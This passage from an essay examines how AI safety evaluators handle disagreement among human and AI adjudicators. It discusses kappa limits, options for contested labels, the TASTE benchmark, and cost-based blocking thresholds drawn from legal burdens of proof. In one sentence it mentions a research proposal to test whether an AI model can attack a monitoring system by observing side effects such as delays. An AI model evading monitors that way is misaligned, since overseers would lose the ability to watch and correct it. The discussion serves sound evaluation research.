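Models don't always agree, either. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes 158,388 pieces of advice from five AI systems on whether to break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. In the basic version of this scenario, GPT-5 always advised breaking the contract, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Two answers from Claude Opus 4.1 to the same question would match at least 92% of the time on average, but its answers would match GPT-5's only 3.9% of the time. An evaluator who tested each model's consistency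 separately would rate both highly and miss this disagreement.

Models also agree less when researchers give them hard cases and different roles. For *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), researchers wrote 500 deliberately controversial criminal cases and had 20 models play 12 kinds of juror, which produced 960 verdicts per case. On average, 64.5% of the verdicts in a case named its most common charge, and only three cases were unanimous. The AI annotators that labelled answers about drugs and weapons also contradicted each other, even though they weren't playing roles.

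Removing randomness does not remove bias either. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested models with their randomness setting at zero and found significant biases in all of them, often similar to those that earlier studies had found in real judges. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reports modest gains in fairness over people, but also large differences between models and variation from run to run. If one model decided every case, a litigant whom it treated unfairly would meet the same bias each time, whereas judges in a court differ in their biases. Posner told the audience that for close calls, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

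### Whether a sharper rule is still the same test

All these methods can produce agreement by changing what adjudicators measure. *The Judge Variable* (2025) makes this objection to software that predicts court decisions, because the software's developers tend to treat uniform outcomes as the correct application of the law. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen similarly dispute the claim that asking a model what a legal text means makes judges more objective.

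Im tested a rule that shows the problem. It uses no AI and checks only whether the agent changed the database when it should have and left it alone otherwise. The rule always gives the same verdict, and it caught all 11 forbidden changes. But it caught only 24 of the 53 wrong database decisions that the annotators had found. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent made a change that was due but got its content or timing wrong.

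The reply is that a standard nobody can apply twice with the same result gives no guidance. A songwriter can't follow it and a developer can't fix a model to meet it. There is a mathematical version of this reply. If adjudicators drawn from the same pool agree with a given kappa, then for any fixed property of the cases, including whatever the standard is supposed to measure:

correlation between one adjudicator's verdicts and the property ≤ √kappa

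Listeners in the pilot study of music disputes had a kappa of about 0.06, so one listener's verdicts could correlate at most 0.24 with any property of the songs. A precise rule could easily do better, even if it measured only part of what matters.

Averaging weakens the reply, however. For the mean verdict of n adjudicators who judge separately, the limit becomes:

√(n × kappa / (1 + (n − 1) × kappa))

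With 20 such listeners, the ceiling rises to about 0.75, though a bias that the listeners share could keep the true figure far below that. Adding listeners can raise the ceiling, but applying a flawed rule more times does not improve its answer.

The case for precise rules is stronger in court than in an evaluation, because a songwriter faces one jury and can't average the verdicts of 20. Evaluators can have large panels judge a sample of items and use the results to test a sharper rule before relying on it. If the rule reverses verdicts on which nearly everyone agreed, it has replaced the standard. If it changes only verdicts on which the panel was split, the standard may already have permitted either verdict, but the rule could still shift the overall harm rate if it always resolves those items in the same direction.

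The new criterion for policy compliance needs the same check. Both annotators called more conversations compliant after adopting it, and the check should focus on those that both had originally called violations.

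## Whether to drop, settle or keep contested cases

Clearer questions and sharper rules can reduce the number of contested cases, but some will remain when an evaluator has to approve or block a system. Imagine that ten adjudicators judge 1,000 of a chatbot's answers, and the developer may release the chatbot only if fewer than 2% are harmful. All ten adjudicators call 900 answers safe and 10 harmful. Of the other 90, 40 get one "harmful" vote and 50 get three. The evaluator has four main options:

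| Policy | Reported harm rate | Released? |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the 90 contested answers | 1.1% (10 of 910) | Yes |
| Let one final adjudicator settle them | Anywhere from 1% to 10% | Depends on the adjudicator |
| Take the strictest view, so that one "harmful" vote is enough | 10% | No |
| Keep the disagreement | 1.1% of the clear answers, plus 90 contested ones | The 2% limit doesn't say |

The cardiac-arrest study by Schoeffer and colleagues tried versions of dropping, settling and keeping contested cases. Doctors often use a 1% chance of recovery as the cutoff for withdrawing life support. For most of the patients who died after doctors withdrew support, three experts per patient estimated the chance of recovery. The researchers then trained models on differently labelled versions of the data.

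| How the researchers labelled the unknown cases | Area under the ROC curve, known cases | Unknown cases where the model would also withdraw support |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped them | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Assumed the treating doctors were right | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Used the most hopeful of three experts | 0.926 | 0.6% |
| Kept all three experts' estimates | 0.927 | 6.7% |

The models scored nearly the same on the known cases, but one would withdraw support from half of the other patients and another from almost none.

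### Dropping contested cases

Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) explain that people have to supply the ground truth for this task but often disagree, so "we focus on finding cases where humans agree".

The argument for dropping contested cases is that an answer key is useful only if other competent people would mostly give the same answers. They don't on contested cases, so a model that disagrees with the key may be as right as the key. Keeping these cases would add errors to every score and make good models harder to tell from bad ones.

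Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for the benchmark, three for each of 45 research questions. One proposed testing whether an AI model can attack a monitoring system more effectively if it can observe side effects such as delays. Ten safety researchers took part, with four assigned to each question. They scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked each researcher's preferences against those of the two researchers in the other pair:

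| Preferences between proposals for the same question | Number | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 370 | 53% |
| After discussion | 353 | 49% |
| After discussion, with strong confidence | 65 | 68% |
| The same, with scores at least two points apart | 19 | 83% |

Discussion alone didn't increase agreement between researchers, which rose only for the preferences they felt sure about. The two filters together removed about 95% of the preferences. Adding comparisons between proposals for different questions produced a benchmark of 92 pairs, with an estimated human agreement of 77%. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. Most of the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

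In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had discussed their judgments while the models had not. The person who replied conceded that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed their judgments.

A more serious objection to dropping cases is that a model could pass every clear case and fail where people most need guidance. Recordings of the TASTE discussions suggest what kinds of disagreement the filters removed. About 17% of the disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, and nobody needs a model's guidance on those. But a research manager would want help with the 23% that came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and the 21% that came from different views of what makes research valuable.

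Models match labels less often on contested cases. According to *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025), earlier researchers found that classifiers of offensive tweets had an F1 score of about 0.91 when all five annotators agreed and 0.62 when only three did. For *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), Bazaid and Zubiaga had three native speakers of the relevant dialect label each of 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments as sexist or not. GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller models trained on the data were wrong on 9–23% of the unanimous comments and 30–45% of the contested ones.

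The second range is less alarming than it looks, because a contested comment has one dissenter among its three annotators, so an annotator picked at random would also disagree with the majority a third of the time. The direction of the models' errors was more informative. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged more than half of the comments that only one annotator had called sexist, and tended to flag content such as religious advice about modesty. The smaller models missed 31–56% of the comments that two annotators had called sexist. A platform choosing between the models would want to know which way each one errs, even if no label on those comments is certain.

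Dropping contested cases would be safer if a deployed system could recognise them and pass them to a person. None of Bazaid and Zubiaga's models could recognise them reliably. The best had an area under the ROC curve of 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. About 31% of the test comments were contested, so a moderation system approved on unanimous comments alone would be untested on nearly a third of similar comments. Dropping contested cases is reasonable for comparing models' skill, as TASTE does, but not for approving a system that will have to handle them.

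### Settling them by authority

A final adjudicator can give every case a label. The argument for appointing one is that a release decision can't wait for agreement, and someone has to be accountable for it. Unlike an anonymous majority, a named adjudicator can apply one threshold throughout and explain it, so developers know what standard to meet.

Settling contested cases makes every label in the finished answer key look equally certain. In the disability study, for example, the overall harm rate depended heavily on how one rater settled the disputes. Evaluators can reduce this problem by publishing the original votes. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents that operate phones, had two experts label outputs independently and flag uncertain cases for a third expert to decide. It measured agreement before the third expert stepped in, so the agreement figure still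 reflects the first two experts' disagreements.

Choosing which authority settles a case is harder. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) examines fair-trial cases at the European Court of Human Rights. A Chamber of seven judges hears most cases, and a few go to the 17-judge Grand Chamber, whose rulings are final. The paper treats only the Grand Chamber's rulings as ground truth, leaving 191 settled cases and 5,902 indeterminate ones.

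A score of 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Models trained on Chamber rulings scored 14 on later Chamber cases and −5 on Grand Chamber cases. Models trained only on Grand Chamber rulings scored 0 on the Chamber cases and 19 on the Grand Chamber cases. The test included just 34 Grand Chamber cases, so luck may explain much of the gap. The results still illustrate the risk that the highest authority decides too few cases to learn from, and that those cases are unlike the rest. The Grand Chamber found violations in 47% of its test cases and the Chambers in 70% of theirs.

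### Taking the strictest view

Under the strictest policy, one "harmful" vote is enough. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Some harms are obvious only to people with particular knowledge or experience.
2. Those people are usually a minority of the panel.
3. A majority vote will therefore tend to call such answers safe, however large the panel is.
4. Missing a harm is worse than blocking a harmless answer.

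The first three have good support. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that the majority may be systematically wrong when only a minority of annotators belong to the group a statement targets. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups seemed to follow rules that marked some conversations as unsafe when the majority had called them safe.

But the premises support listening to people who know about a particular harm, not to anyone who objects. A single careless annotator could also get an answer labelled harmful, and a larger panel is more likely to include one. If 3% of people would call an answer harmful, at least one member of a panel of three will do so about 9% of the time, and at least one member of a panel of 104 about 96% of the time. Aroyo and colleagues had 104 reliable raters and counted a rating as "unsafe" if the rater answered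 "yes" to any of 16 questions. By that measure, 33% of all ratings were unsafe. If one such rating were enough to label a conversation unsafe, nearly all of the 350 conversations would probably get that label.

The court study shows how much the rule for contested cases can change a model's prediction. For one case, models trained to count a violation if any judge had found one gave an average prediction of 0.93, compared with 0.02 for models trained only on unanimous Chamber cases.

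Strictness can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. If a filter blocks religious advice because one annotator finds it sexist, religious users, who may also be a minority, lose access to that advice. A more targeted remedy is to choose who sits on the panel. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) describes "jury learning", in which developers specify a panel's demographic make-up and a model predicts how that panel would judge the content. This makes the choice of panel visible, though someone still has to make it.

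### Keeping the disagreement

Schoeffer and colleagues recommend a three-step evaluation:

1. Separate the cases with known labels from the indeterminate ones.
2. Measure performance in the usual way on the known cases.
3. On the indeterminate cases, compare what different models predict, without calling any of them correct.

An evaluator of harmful answers could likewise report results separately for clear and contested cases, and add the verdict shares. The argument is that a mistake on a clear case is evidence against the model, while a mismatch on a contested case may only show which annotators the model agreed with. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that a single label can encode one group's idea of harm without anyone noticing. Separate reports can also reveal trade-offs. When Bazaid and Zubiaga trained their smaller models on vote shares instead of majority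 labels, the models generally moved closer to the annotators on contested comments and further from them on unanimous ones.

Whether a case counts as contested depends on how many adjudicators judge it. If 20% of people would call an answer harmful, three adjudicators will all agree about it 52% of the time, but ten will all agree only 11% of the time. A developer could therefore make the contested group look small by hiring fewer adjudicators. Evaluators should report how many people judged each answer.

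The main objection to keeping contested cases is that an evaluator who accurately reports that 90 answers are contested still has to decide whether to approve or block the chatbot.

### A threshold based on costs

Decision theory offers a way to act without settling the disagreement. Let p be the chance of a harm verdict, C_harm the cost of allowing a harmful answer, and C_block the cost of blocking an acceptable one. Allowing the answer has an expected cost of p × C_harm, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_block. Blocking is cheaper when:

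p > C_block / (C_block + C_harm)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* derives the equivalent rule for criminal trials. If a missed harm is nine times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold for blocking is 1/(1 + 9) = 10%. An answer that 3 of 10 adjudicators condemn has a probability of 0.3 of being harmful, if we take the votes at face value. Allowing it has an expected loss of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, compared with 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for blocking it, so the evaluator should block it even though most adjudicators would allow it.

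| Cost of a missed harm, relative to a wrongful block | Block when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |

Majority vote is the special case where missing a harm is as bad as flagging something harmless. With nine or fewer adjudicators, a 10% threshold is equivalent to the strictest view, that one objection is enough, because one vote out of nine is already 11%. With 1,000 adjudicators, the same threshold would require more than 100 objections.

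The rule can give different answers for a single output and a whole system. Using the verdict shares as chances, the 1,000 chatbot answers contain 10 + (40 × 0.1) + (50 × 0.3) = 29 expected harms. With a cost ratio of nine:

| Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Release the chatbot unfiltered | 29 × 9 = 261 |
| Block the chatbot | 971 × 1 = 971 |
| Release it, but block the 60 answers with at least three "harmful" votes | (4 × 9) + 35 = 71 |

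Releasing the chatbot is better than blocking it, and filtering is better still if a filter can find those 60 answers. A 2% limit would have blocked the chatbot, because its average verdict share is 2.9%. That limit makes sense only if missing a harm is 49 times as bad as withholding an acceptable answer. Any fixed limit on harm implies such a ratio, whether or not the people who set it had one in mind.

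### What the chance refers to

The calculation treated three votes out of ten as a 30% chance, but whether that is right depends on what a verdict is.

If verdicts are judgments of fact, p is the chance that the answer is harmful, and the votes are evidence about it. Less reliable adjudicators can then justify more caution. Suppose half of similar answers are harmful, and each of ten adjudicators independently judges 80% of answers correctly. If three vote "harmful" and seven vote "safe", the answer has a 0.4% chance of being harmful, and the evaluator should allow it. If adjudicators are right only 60% of the time, the same votes leave a 16% chance, and the evaluator should block the answer.

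If verdicts create the facts, p is the chance that whoever has the final say will condemn the answer. For one adjudicator drawn from a population where 30% would condemn it, that chance is 30%. For a majority vote of 11 such adjudicators, it is about 8%, which is below the threshold.

If the standard permits both verdicts, there may be no hidden fact to estimate or ruling to predict. The 30% is then the share of people who would find the answer harmful, and the formula weighs their interests against everyone else's. A group that always loses out could fairly object, even if the total loss across everyone is as low as possible.

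Ten votes are also a small sample. Even if only 10% of the population would condemn an answer, at least three of ten adjudicators would condemn it 7% of the time.

### Who should set the costs

Developers lose customers when they block acceptable answers, while a missed harm often hurts other people. A developer who alone sets the weight of missed harms relative to wrongly blocked answers therefore has a reason to set that ratio too low. Annotators shouldn't set it either. If their instructions say to mark doubtful answers as harmful, and the evaluator then applies a 10% threshold, the same caution counts twice. It would be better for annotators to judge the answer, and for someone accountable to the people affected by either kind of error to set the ratio. For an approval that binds the public, that probably means a regulator or legislature. Whoever sets the ratio should publish it before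 seeing the results, since choosing it afterwards can make almost any system pass or fail.

One ratio won't suit every harm. A rude joke and instructions for making a poison may each get three out of ten votes for "harmful", but missing the poison instructions is far worse. *Burden of Proof*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, compares legal thresholds with medical treatment. Doctors consider how likely the illness is, how much the treatment would help and how much it would harm someone who didn't need it. They don't start from how many healthy people should suffer side effects to save one sick person.

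### How courts handle doubt

Courts deal with doubt about facts through burdens of proof. In a civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that their account is more likely than not, which legal theorists often interpret as a probability above 50%. Prosecutors in criminal cases have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, conviction requires a 90% probability of guilt. O. J. Simpson was acquitted of murder but lost a civil suit over the same killing.

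The threshold for a criminal conviction is high because convicting an innocent person is a worse mistake than acquitting a guilty one. In safety evaluation, allowing a harmful answer is often worse than blocking an acceptable one, so the same reasoning leads to a low threshold. But a low threshold can block many acceptable answers. If every blocked answer had just over a 10% chance of being harmful, nearly 90% of them would be acceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a threshold of 50% minimises the expected number of mistakes, so a lower threshold means accepting more mistakes in exchange for less serious ones.

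Legal theorists disagree about how flexible thresholds should be. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, wants judges to minimise the expected harm from injustice. But Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, points out that courts apply the same criminal standard to war crimes and petty theft. A fixed standard is easier to apply and harder to manipulate. Evaluators might compromise by setting one threshold in advance for each broad type of harm.

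Another approach borrows from appeal judges, who often let any reasonable jury verdict stand. An evaluator could mark a model wrong only when it contradicts nearly all the adjudicators, and accept either label otherwise. This is fair to the model, but a model could then label every contested answer safe without being marked wrong.

Courts re-examine some cases on appeal. Evaluators can do this more cheaply by assigning extra adjudicators to answers where their votes might change the decision. With a 10% threshold and ten initial votes, an answer with one or two "harmful" votes should go to a larger panel, while one with eight probably doesn't need to. Both users whose requests a filter blocks and people harmed by answers it allows should be able to ask for a review, because rechecking only one kind of label would bias the results.
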